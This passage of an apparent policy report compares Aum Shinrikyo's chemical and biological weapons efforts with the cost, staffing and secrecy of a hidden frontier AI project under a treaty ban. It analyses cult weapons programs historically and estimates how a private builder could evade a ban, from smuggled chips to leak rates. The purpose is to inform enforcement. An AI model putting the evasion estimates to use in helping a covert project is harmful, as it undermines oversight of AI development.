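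Chemical weapons experts told the Senate subcommittee's staff that tens of thousands could have died in the subway if Aum had made better sarin and spread it more effectively. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* suggests that Aum might have needed only a little more time or luck to do far more harm. Danzig and colleagues give no number, but they agree that purer sarin would have made the attack much deadlier. Nakagawa believed that Aum was a few years from mass production. A higher death toll is easy to believe, because Aum had purer sarin until that January. But to kill tens of thousands, it would also have had to spread the gas well, which it had never done reliably.

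### Uranium, lasers and earthquake machines

Asahara's followers also pursued weapons that were far beyond their capabilities. Hayakawa spent 180 days in Russia over 21 trips between 1992 and 1995. The table draws on findings by the Senate subcommittee's staff.

| Goal | What Aum did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Bought a 500,000-acre sheep farm in Western Australia for about $400,000, and eight mining leases | Left Australia in 1994, with no reported mining |
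| A nuclear warhead | Hayakawa's notes asked what one would cost and listed several prices | No known purchase, and perhaps no real negotiation |
| Laser weapons | Sought out a Russian Nobel laureate and broke into two Japanese companies | Documents and blueprints, but no known weapon |
| An earthquake machine | Sent members to Belgrade to read the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers | No known device |
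| 1,000 assault rifles | Put more than 100 members to work copying a Russian design | Some finished guns and many parts |

The Australian venture ran into trouble almost immediately. When Asahara flew to Perth with 24 followers in September 1993, customs officers found dangerous chemicals in their luggage, and Endo and Nakagawa paid fines. The next month Australia refused the group visas. Australian police later concluded that the group had tested nerve agent on sheep at the farm. A chemist whom Danzig's team consulted was unconvinced, because the traces in the soil and wool might have come from natural decay.

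### Why so much effort produced so little

Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the engineering of the nuclear and chemical projects, blame "unchecked fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints, and a capricious leadership". The interviews by Danzig and colleagues contain many examples of all three.

Asahara and his scientists loved science fiction, and in about 1993 he told them to read more of it and turn what they read into weapons. They discussed plasma guns that would dissolve human bodies and miles-wide mirrors in space that would burn cities. When a project became difficult, they often lost interest and started another. One follower admitted that they all knew which cartoons and magazines Asahara took his ideas from and thought the ideas were silly, but they worked on them anyway.

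The group also believed it should make everything itself, partly for secrecy and partly because its leaders thought this would be quicker and cheaper. When a European company said a sprayer would take two months to arrive, a small delay in a program that ran for years, Asahara ordered his followers to build one instead. It broke repeatedly, including just as they were about to attack a royal wedding parade.

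Nakagawa said that all of the group's activities followed Asahara's moods. Shoko Egawa, a journalist who covered Aum from its early days and whom it tried to kill, similarly told The Japan Times that she thinks its crimes came from his impulses, not from any plan to take power. One of his ministers, however, testified that the aim had been to control the world. Asahara may well have had that ambition, but he never stuck to a plan that could have achieved it.

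Danzig and colleagues put more weight on how the group chose and ranked its people. Asahara let only a small circle of trusted followers do the important weapons work. This kept the work well hidden, but it meant Aum couldn't advertise for a bacteriologist as a company could. Instead, it gave the job of growing bacteria to the trusted member whose training seemed closest, who had studied viruses.

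Rank within the circle depended on religious standing and on loyalty to Asahara. Endo stayed in charge through years of failure because of his seniority, which he owed largely to his religious achievements and his talent for raising money. Tsuchiya was the best chemist but had little authority, and even his assistants outranked him. When he objected in 1994 that a method favored by more senior members was worse than his own, Murai scolded him and Aum used the worse method.

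This system also rewarded people who overstated their progress. Endo once showed a colleague something under a microscope as proof that he had made the anthrax deadly, but the colleague was a telecommunications engineer and couldn't judge it. When the attacks failed, Endo blamed the sprayers. As Tsuchiya's work started to succeed, Endo kept promoting his own, and Danzig and colleagues think that Aum used botulinum alongside sarin in one attack because Endo wanted a share of the credit. It isn't clear how far he was deceiving others or himself. An outside expert might have been able to check his claims quickly, but secrecy made it impossible to ask one.

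### Tacit knowledge, and why chemistry went better

Bleek explains tacit knowledge with the example of riding a bicycle. A book about cycling won't teach anyone to balance. A beginner has to fall off and try again, and even an expert rider can't put the skill fully into words. Much laboratory work is similar. Two people can follow the same written procedure and get different results because one of them has learned from practice what a healthy culture looks like, or how to tell when something has started to go wrong.

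Endo had read the scientific literature but had little practical experience with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when his team published its findings, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He added that a properly trained chemist could follow a recipe. Tsuchiya learned mostly from published work, and his training had already given him the practical skills to use it.

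Danzig and colleagues give other reasons for the difference. Chemical ingredients have many legitimate uses, so Aum could buy them through its own companies, while dangerous bacteria were hard to get without attracting attention. Chemists can also find out fairly quickly what they have made, whereas Aum's leaders never knew whether their anthrax failed because it was harmless from the start, had weakened in storage or had died in the sprayer.

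Tsuchiya was also better at his job than Endo. Danzig and colleagues accept that this mattered but think the general differences between chemistry and biology mattered more. They are probably right, though comparing one chemist with one biologist can't prove it. Chemistry wasn't easy for Aum either. Tsuchiya knew enough for laboratory work, but a factory needed people who had built and run chemical plants, and Aum had none.

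### The police

Japanese police missed several opportunities to stop Aum. One of the killers dropped an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' home. Egawa suggests this may have helped the group, because the clue seemed too obvious to be real. Officers took 16 days to question Aum, and by then Asahara and several of the killers had left for Germany. In 1993 neighbors complained about the stench from the anthrax. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. After the Matsumoto attack, investigators focused on a local man who had chemicals at home.

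Japanese law also hindered the police. It gave religious organizations strong protection and did not ban making poison gas. Even after the police found sarin residue outside the compound, they needed a specific crime, such as a kidnapping, before they could act. The Senate subcommittee's staff found that no American law enforcement or intelligence agency had considered Aum dangerous before March 1995. But some American companies became suspicious of its orders, and those sales fell through.

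Yet even minor police action badly disrupted Aum's weapons work. In October 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that Aum was preparing to make chemical weapons on the site. The group assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. The three spent about 50 days in custody. Court cases and a feud with local villagers then took up much of the leaders' time. Those leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, so the biological program didn't restart until 1992.

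Complaints about the smell in 1993 brought police to the door, and Aum moved production out of Tokyo. The newspaper report of January 1995 had a greater effect, prompting a clean-up that lasted until the end of February. Nakagawa says he went without sleep for the first three days. Murai covered the outside of the factory with plastic sheeting and put a statue of the Buddha at the entrance.

Asahara never gave up the weapons out of fear of the police, but that fear led him to lose time, equipment and his best sarin. Danzig and colleagues therefore conclude that police pressure can be very disruptive even when it doesn't deter. It can also be dangerous, as Aum's leaders attacked the subway because they expected a raid and hoped to disrupt the investigation. But the group had already used sarin several times when no raid was imminent, so leaving it alone would hardly have been safer.

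### Comfort and concern

Bleek finds both comfort and concern in this history. He is comforted that biological weapons turned out to be much harder to make than many people had claimed. Aum had millions of dollars to spend on them, some relevant training and years to try. He thinks it had more than enough reasons to fail. Even with the right bacteria, it would probably have struggled to grow them, then infected its own members, and then spread too little to hurt many other people. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, also stressed that the group failed despite impressive resources and dedicated people.

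Another group might avoid many of Aum's mistakes by choosing its experts for their skill, buying reliable equipment and testing what it made. Aum's members also persisted through accidents and poisonings, moving from botulinum to anthrax to sarin and replacing the truck that caught fire with a better one. Danzig and colleagues compare the threat from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty but some are loaded.

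These two readings are compatible, but it is hard to know how much weight to give each. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the subway attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared happened in that time. That might mean that such weapons are even harder to make than Aum's failures suggest, or that few groups have tried. When Bleek wrote, he knew of only one other attempt outside governments to make and spread an airborne biological weapon, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

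## What does a frontier AI project cost, and which individuals could pay for it?

Aum spent $30 million on a sarin factory that never worked, and more money wouldn't have fixed it. Wealth alone is more useful for building AI, because most of the enormous cost is for chips and electricity, which anyone with the money can buy while the work is legal.

### The final training run

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is one of the few frontier models whose cost outsiders have estimated in detail. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours. An H100-hour is one H100 chip running for one hour, so 100,000 chips would need a little over 100 days. At a rental price of about $2 an hour per chip, the run cost about $490 million.

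Epoch AI checked this estimate by spreading the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and adding the cost of electricity, and again got $490 million. But both methods use the same number of hours, which comes partly from vague public statements by xAI. Electricity is a small part of the total, since the run used about 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost between $25 million and $62 million at the prices Epoch AI assumes.

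The cost of a run today is harder to estimate. Epoch AI finds that frontier training costs multiply by 3.5 each year, more slowly than the computing used, because each dollar buys about 49 percent more chip performance every year. At that rate, a successor to Grok 4's run would cost about $2.8 billion by December 2026. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is roughly a doubling each year, which would put today's run at about $1.3 billion. The database covers only some models, and companies now disclose little about their largest ones, so the slower rate is probably too low.

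### The rest of the program

The final training run is only a small part of the cost, since developers also use research computing for experiments, generating training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less, $141 million and $216 million over a year. Multiplying the cost of a $490 million final run by each company's ratio of total to final-run spending gives a rough cost for the whole program.

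| Company | Share of research computing spent on final runs | Research computing implied by a $490 million run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $5.1 billion |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $4.0 billion |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $2.2 billion |

MiniMax's ratio is the least certain of the three. Much of its final training went into a video model, Hailuo, and without that model its share could be as low as 12 percent, close to Z.ai's. A builder should therefore plan to spend $4 billion or $5 billion, and would be lucky to spend only $2.2 billion.

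None of these figures includes salaries. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs. If that still held, a program with $5.1 billion of computing would cost $7 billion to $10 billion. The staff share has probably fallen because computing budgets have grown faster than payrolls, but salaries would still add a good deal to the cost.

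All of this buys a model that was at the frontier in mid-2025. If the rest of the program has grown in proportion to the final training run, OpenAI's ratio implies that a developer would need $13 billion to $30 billion of research computing to be at the frontier today.

### Renting and buying

These prices assume that the builder can rent chips at the going rate, but that rate depends on the buyer and the length of the contract. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. A newcomer who wanted a hundred thousand chips for four months would be buying at these higher short-term prices.

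Computing capacity is at least available to rent. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. But their share is likely to grow, and a private builder would be bidding against them.

Owning the hardware takes much more money at the start. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, and the operating cost at another $0.9 billion a year. Somebody has to provide the $38 billion before training starts, but not all of it is a cost of the first model, because the owner can use the data center for several models or rent it out if the project fails.

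### What the leading companies spend

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's tripling. Nolan reports that Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total is close to the wealth of the world's richest person.

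A private builder wouldn't need to match all of this spending, because much of it pays for answering customers' questions. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Someone with no customers could avoid most of the other $5.6 billion or so.

But customers also pay for the research. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion nearly covered its operating expenses of $17.5 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. Epoch AI also traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centers, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply. A billionaire working alone would have to replace the money that customers, investors and lenders provide.

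### How many people are rich enough

The Swiss bank UBS counted just over 3,300 billionaires in 2026, with a combined wealth of $19.7 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Global Billionaire Count Tops 3,000 as UBS Reports Record Wealth* (2026). BusinessStats' *How Many Billionaires Are There in the World?* (2026) lists 3,428 billionaires with $20.1 trillion, and reports that Musk became the first trillionaire in June.

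Most of the 3,300 billionaires could not pay for a frontier program. On the *Forbes* list for 2025, the 700th richest person had $5.1 billion, and only about 30 people had more than $50 billion. More people will have passed each of those levels since, because billionaires' combined wealth rose by nearly a quarter in a year, according to UBS.

These people also could not spend everything they own. Most large fortunes are shares in a company that the owner founded or inherited, and selling many at once lowers the price, incurs tax and weakens the owner's control. Musk sold nearly $40 billion of Tesla shares between November 2021 and December 2022, partly to buy Twitter. This was one of the largest personal sales ever, but only about an eighth of his peak fortune. Tesla's share price fell by about two thirds in 2022, for several reasons, and many investors named his selling as one of them.

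An owner can also borrow against shares, and some rich people keep much of their money in assets that are easier to sell. A determined billionaire might be able to turn a third of a fortune into cash, though that share is high for a founder and perhaps low for a hedge fund manager. Under that assumption, the 2025 list gives roughly these numbers, with some interpolation between the ranks.

| Project | Cash needed | Fortune needed | People with that much |
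|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing for a model like Grok 4 | $5 billion | $15 billion | About 150 |
| The same for today's frontier, low estimate | $13 billion | $40 billion | About 40 |
| The same for today's frontier, high estimate | $30 billion | $90 billion | About 20 |
| One year of OpenAI's computing in 2026 | $50 billion | $150 billion | 6 |

In theory, dozens of people could pay for one attempt at a frontier AI project. Very few could pay for a second attempt a year or two later, when the price might have tripled, and hardly anyone would risk a third of their fortune on a single project. Still, AsiaOne's *The number of billionaires surges past 3,000* (2026) reports that UBS found nearly three quarters of the world's richest people wanted to invest in "moonshot" projects, though these could equally be rockets or cancer drugs rather than AI.

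### What Aum's money would have bought

Aum was reputed to have $1 billion in 1995, which is about $2.2 billion in 2026 dollars. The lowest estimate of its wealth, $300 million, is about $650 million in 2026 dollars. Both figures include land and buildings, so the table overstates how much money the group had available to spend.

| Item | Cost | With $2.2 billion | With $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|
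| A year of MiniMax's research computing | $141 million | 15 times over | 4 times over |
| Grok 4's final run | $490 million | 4 times over | Once |
| All the research computing for such a model | $2.2 billion to $5.1 billion | Between 43% and all of it | At most 30% |
| A one-gigawatt data center | $38 billion | 6% | 2% |

A group with Aum Shinrikyo's wealth could therefore rent enough chips in 2026 for the last hundred days of a well-known model's development, provided that somebody else had already done the research on how to use them. It could also run a respectable small AI company for a few years, but it couldn't keep up with the leading companies for even one.

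### xAI

Musk has tested what a large fortune can do in AI more thoroughly than anyone else. He had already seen donations fall short at OpenAI. Its backers announced $1 billion in pledges when it started as a nonprofit in 2015, but it received only about $130 million in donations. Musk left its board in 2018, and that December he warned its leaders by email, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the next year so that it could take investors' money.

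xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, eight months after Musk founded it. In 2024 it turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data center called Colossus. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, states in its prospectus that the first cluster was online in 122 days. It had 100,000 H100s, worth about $3 billion at the usual price. Other companies had expected a project of that size to take years, so money and impatience can evidently save a good deal of time, at least when there is an empty building to start from.

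Most of xAI's money came from people other than Elon Musk. Between May 2024 and January 2026, the company announced funding rounds of $6 billion, $6 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion, a total of $42 billion, of which at least $5 billion was debt. The investors included Marc Andreessen's firm, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the chipmaker Nvidia. SpaceX and Tesla each put in about $2 billion. Musk runs both companies, but they have many other shareholders.

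SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus, reports capital spending of $12.7 billion by its AI business in 2025, or about $1.06 billion a month. In the first three months of 2026, this rose to $7.7 billion, or about $2.6 billion a month. The business, which includes the social network X (formerly Twitter, bought by xAI in March 2025), also had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. The loss overlaps with the capital spending, because it includes depreciation of equipment that earlier capital spending had paid for. Epoch AI judges that, despite its spending in 2025, the company was probably only fifth in computing capacity among the leading developers at the end of that year.

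For a while, xAI's models were as good as anyone's. In February 2025, Grok 3 took first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. When Grok 4 came out in July, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above every other model it had measured. OpenAI's GPT-5 narrowly overtook it the next month. xAI had reached the frontier less than two and a half years after it was founded, which is the best evidence that a rich newcomer can get there.

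SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in an all-share deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. By then xAI was spending far more than it earned, and SpaceX's profitable satellite internet business could help cover the losses. SpaceX's own debts had reached $29.1 billion by the end of March, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*.

In May, SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, one of xAI's main rivals, for $1.25 billion a month. By October, Anthropic's prospectus showed two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). Google will also pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (*SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元*, 2026). That is more than $11 an hour for each chip. These chips are probably newer than the H100 and do several times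 as much work, but the price is another sign that a project can't count on paying only $2 an hour.

There are two accounts of why SpaceX had so much computing capacity to rent. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity that it could take back later. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a less flattering account from Bloomberg, that xAI's engineers could not get the original Colossus to work well for Grok because it mixed several generations of chips, its network was aging, and there were delays in linking it to two other sites more than ten miles away. The accounts are compatible, since these problems could explain why the capacity was unused. Building the data center so quickly may have contributed to them.

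The Chinese article describes other problems at the company, which accidentally deleted important training data, lost many senior staff and spent months trying to train a coding model on the output of Anthropic's Claude. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November these rentals brought in more than half of SpaceX's income. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) compares the business to a property company. SpaceX was still training a new model, Grok 5, and may yet catch up, but by late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

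### Other private money

DeepSeek came closer than xAI to relying on one man's resources alone. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money running the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for its early work from the fund instead of seeking outside investors. High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips for its own research. DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips for DeepSeek-V3's final training run would have cost about $5.6 million. That figure drew wide attention, although DeepSeek said explicitly that it excluded earlier research and experiments. At OpenAI's ratio, the whole program would have cost nearly $60 million, and outside estimates of DeepSeek's hardware spending are much higher. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then a few months old, on several reasoning tests.

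In 2023 a nonprofit funded by Jed McCaleb, an American programmer who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, spent about $500 million on 24,000 H100s through a new company, Voltage Park. Running continuously, the chips could have completed Grok 4's final training run in about 14 months. Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months inefficient, but 14 months is not unreasonably long. So one person whose wealth is fairly modest by the standards of this list has already funded enough hardware for a slow frontier run, though Voltage Park rented the chips to other people.

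Sam Bankman-Fried's motive was closer to that of an ideological movement. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI. In 2022 his companies invested $500 million in Anthropic, a frontier AI company then at an early stage. They received a stake of about 8 percent without voting rights, which gave him no say over what Anthropic built. The money turned out to belong largely to customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. He went to prison for fraud, and the exchange's administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

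Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the field's best-known researchers, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024 and announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Within a year the company had raised $3 billion without releasing anything. Investors were evidently willing to fund a secretive project with no customers because of the people running it. But $3 billion is less than Anthropic spent on computing in a typical month of the third quarter of 2026.

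### Has anyone done it alone?

No one has reached the frontier on a personal fortune alone. Musk reached it with tens of billions of dollars from investors and lenders. Liang used his own firm's profits and came within months of the leaders, but catching up cost much less then. McCaleb bought the chips but never tried to reach the frontier.

This is partly a matter of choice. Musk could probably have paid for Grok 4 himself by selling shares, but he had no reason to when investors were eager to give him money. While AI is legal and fashionable, the people best able to fund a project alone can also most easily raise the money from others. The lack of recorded cases therefore doesn't prove that an individual couldn't pay for one.

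Control of a company may matter more than personal wealth. Mark Zuckerberg owns only about an eighth of Meta but holds most of the votes, and the company made over $70 billion of capital investments in 2025. A founder in that position can commit more money to AI in a year than almost anyone could raise by selling everything they own. Directors and shareholders may complain or sue, but they can't easily outvote him. Although one man can decide what Meta does, it is an established company and so falls outside the definition of a private builder.

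### The bill under a ban

A halt agreement would cut off the sources of money that have paid for nearly all frontier AI development. A hidden project could not sell shares to the public, borrow from banks or earn revenue from customers, and it could hardly rent chips from a monitored data center. The builder would have to rely on a private fortune and whatever a few accomplices could add.

The forbidden work might also be much cheaper. The draft treaty bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Denain and Wu's method for pricing a run can be applied to that limit. It divides the number of operations by what one chip really achieves in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly price. If training uses a quarter of an H100's top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the cost at $2 an hour is

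10^24 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $2.2 million.

Training a model large enough to break the treaty would cost about $1.2 million to $5.6 million across Denain and Wu's range of efficiencies and prices. Adding nine times as much for experiments brings the middle estimate to only $22 million. Aum's sarin factory cost about $65 million in today's money, so a fringe group far poorer than Aum could afford to break the treaty, although its model would be well short of the present frontier.

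Repeating Grok 4's training in secret would cost more, but a hidden builder could spread the work over several years. Completing the required 246 million H100-hours in three years would take about 9,400 chips. They would cost around $290 million at 2025 prices and, under Epoch AI's assumptions about power, draw about 12 megawatts. Experiments would add to these totals by an amount that depends on what the builder already knew when the ban began.

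Smuggled chips would also cost more than legal ones. If the price rose tenfold, to $2.9 billion for the 9,400 chips, about 300 people could still pay it, assuming they can turn a third of their wealth into cash. Finding that many chips for sale outside the monitored supply would be harder than paying for them.

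## Could such a project find and keep the people it needs?

A builder with enough money and chips would still need people who know how to use them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026) estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands, depending on who is counted. The paper puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and the number of people who know at least the basics in the millions. The 5,000 figure comes from adding up the people credited on six recent models, then allowing for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish such lists.

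| Model | Developer | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |

Each company decides whom to credit, so the lists aren't strictly comparable. But the three Chinese teams at the bottom of the table all built strong models with fewer than 200 people. A private builder with no products to support would probably need a team of about that size.

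Some of these people gather and filter training data. Others test changes to the model's design, keep thousands of chips working together, or handle post-training. Much of the skill lies in choosing which ideas to pursue. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100s' worth of computing to develop. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and people who have worked on large runs are best able to tell which ideas will still work.

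Few people could lead a project like this. Scher and colleagues think that a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI development. They quote David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI lab and said in 2025 that the number of people he would trust with a huge computing budget was "sub-150". This is one person's impression, but hiring such people was part of his job.

Ordinary technology firms employ very few machine-learning researchers. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) looks for them among three million consultants. Its middle estimate for Publicis Sapient, which has 21,000 staff, is six. Fujitsu, with 62,000 staff, also has about six, and Visium, a Swiss firm of 75, has about five. A builder who bought a large technology company could therefore end up with thousands of engineers and hardly any researchers.

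### The price of talent

The best researchers are extremely expensive. Meta has reportedly offered some of them up to $300 million over four years (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026), and *AI Sovereignty* (2026) mentions packages worth billions. At $75 million a year each, 150 people would cost more than $11 billion a year, over twice the likely cost of all the research computing behind a model like Grok 4. Most researchers earn far less, but a newcomer might have to pay top rates to the few who could lead the project.

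Even a generous offer can fail, because AI experts have other options. In late 2024 Vik Bajaj, who later co-founded Project Prometheus with Jeff Bezos, approached the Caltech professor Anima Anandkumar and her husband Benedikt Jenik, an AI engineer. According to AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026), the letter offered the couple 35 percent of the company, a joint salary of $1 million that would double after three months, and more than $2 billion in funding. They carried on with the company they had already started, and in August 2026 they unveiled an AI model for physics. Prometheus still raised $12 billion without them in June 2026.

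Famous researchers can also raise large sums themselves. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026 to automate research. By December it had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab with "a couple dozen people" and no product, raised $1 billion in a single round (Rojas, 2026, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*). Rojas cites one count of more than 40 such labs that have raised over $40 billion in total since 2024, and a narrower count of 29 labs with $23 billion.

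A billionaire has to compete with investors who will let researchers run their own companies. But one famous founder can solve much of the recruitment problem. Discovery Loop, for example, received thousands of applications within 24 hours of its launch. It's too early to say whether a few dozen people can build a frontier model, because Flapping Airplanes has no product to sell and Discovery Loop is four months old.

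Keeping a team can be harder than hiring one. Musk founded xAI with 11 other people, many of them from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and by the end of March 2026 all 11 had reportedly left. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced his departure on February 10. Jimmy Ba, a co-author of one of the most cited papers in AI, resigned within a day, reportedly amid tension over demands for better models. The research firm SemiAnalysis had already linked the company's high turnover to 12-hour days and seven-day weeks, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*.

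The Next Web concludes that xAI's problems were mainly organizational, and that money cannot rebuild a research culture once the people who created it have left. xAI had plenty of money and chips. But most of its founders stayed long enough to help it reach the frontier in 2025. If a private builder wanted only one dangerous model, losing staff after building it might not matter.

Musk then bought a whole team at once when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, in August 2026. According to anonymous insiders cited in Pearl (2026), *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, Musk told the new staff he needed them to catch up. The price covered Cursor's products and customers as well as its staff. Very few private builders could afford to recruit this way, and the new employees are as free to leave as the old ones were.

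### Recruiting under a ban

Most researchers, though not all, would probably refuse to work on an illegal project. Scher expects that under a halt agreement, total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. He reasons that people and companies usually obey the law, that violators might go to prison, that the work would carry a stigma, and that investors would withdraw. He calls the estimate informal and "speculative", doesn't derive it from data, and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

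If effort fell in proportion to the number of people, the estimate would leave these numbers still at work.

| Researchers before the ban | 1% continue | 10% continue |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

Two hundred people could staff a project the size of DeepSeek's. But they would be scattered across many countries and hard for a private builder to find, and secret government projects might want them too. Scher suggests that the authorities run sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project. Researchers would then have good reason to distrust a genuine offer. Under the draft treaty, governments would also interview people who used to do the banned research and track where they work.

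Everyone who refused to join would be an outsider who knew about the project. Reuters obtained the Prometheus offer letter less than two years after Bajaj's first dinner with the couple. The leak did little harm because the company was legal, but a similar leak could end an illegal project.

A ban would help a private builder in one way, by putting thousands of experts out of work. Some would be angry, and some would still believe in their work. Scher and colleagues anticipate this and point to the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. If governments closed the AI companies and offered the staff nothing, Scher's 10 percent might be too low.

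Scher mainly considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI companies, and rogue academics or poorly funded researchers who may have ideological motives. He expects the last group to make slow progress, if any. A billionaire who funded such researchers would fall between these categories. The billionaire could buy them chips and pay their salaries, but could not provide the colleagues who had decided to obey the law.

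### Devotion instead of pay

A movement or cult could rely on devotion instead of the salaries a billionaire would offer, and the threat of prison may not deter its members. High pay doesn't guarantee that employees will stay quiet. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 and warned publicly about the risks.

But devotion also limits whom a group can recruit. Suppose one frontier researcher in a thousand would join a particular cult, a made-up and probably generous figure. Out of 20,000 researchers, that gives 20 recruits, who might all specialize in the same thing. The chance of getting even one of Luan's 150 is 1 − 0.999^150, or about 14 percent. Aum had the same difficulty when it put a man trained in viruses in charge of growing bacteria. A movement whose ideas were already popular in the field would do much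 better. If one researcher in fifty sympathized, it could choose from 400.

Devoted people may also be slow to report bad news. Promising ideas often fail at a larger scale, so a leader needs to hear early that an expensive run is going wrong. Members who revere the leader, or who have given up their homes and families to join, have strong reasons to say that all is well. Ordinary companies can have this problem too. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a former xAI engineer alleges that the company fired him after he raised safety concerns. A cult member with the same worries would have much more to lose by speaking up than this engineer, who could go to court and now runs a think tank on AI safety.

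Hiring staff who don't know the group's real aims would work only while AI development is legal. Under a ban, any engineer who helped train a large model would know the work was a crime, although electricians and people who label data might not.

### How long could they keep the secret?

The risk of exposure rises quickly with the number of people involved. The formula behind the unilateralist's curse, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, also gives a project's chance of exposure in a given year, where *N* is the number of members and *p* is each member's chance of exposing it that year. If *p* is 1 percent, a project with 20 members has an 18 percent chance of exposure each year, and one with 200 members has an 87 percent chance.

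The 1 percent is only an illustration, and the best-known published estimates are much lower. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of how secrets leak in order to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. For a group of constant size, he gives the chance of exposure within *t* years as

*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]).

He estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders eventually revealed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

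| Secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

These rates are about 40 to 2,400 times lower than 1 percent. The next table applies them to a secret AI project, using the simpler formula from the start of this discussion. Three years is the length of the slow, hidden training run priced earlier.

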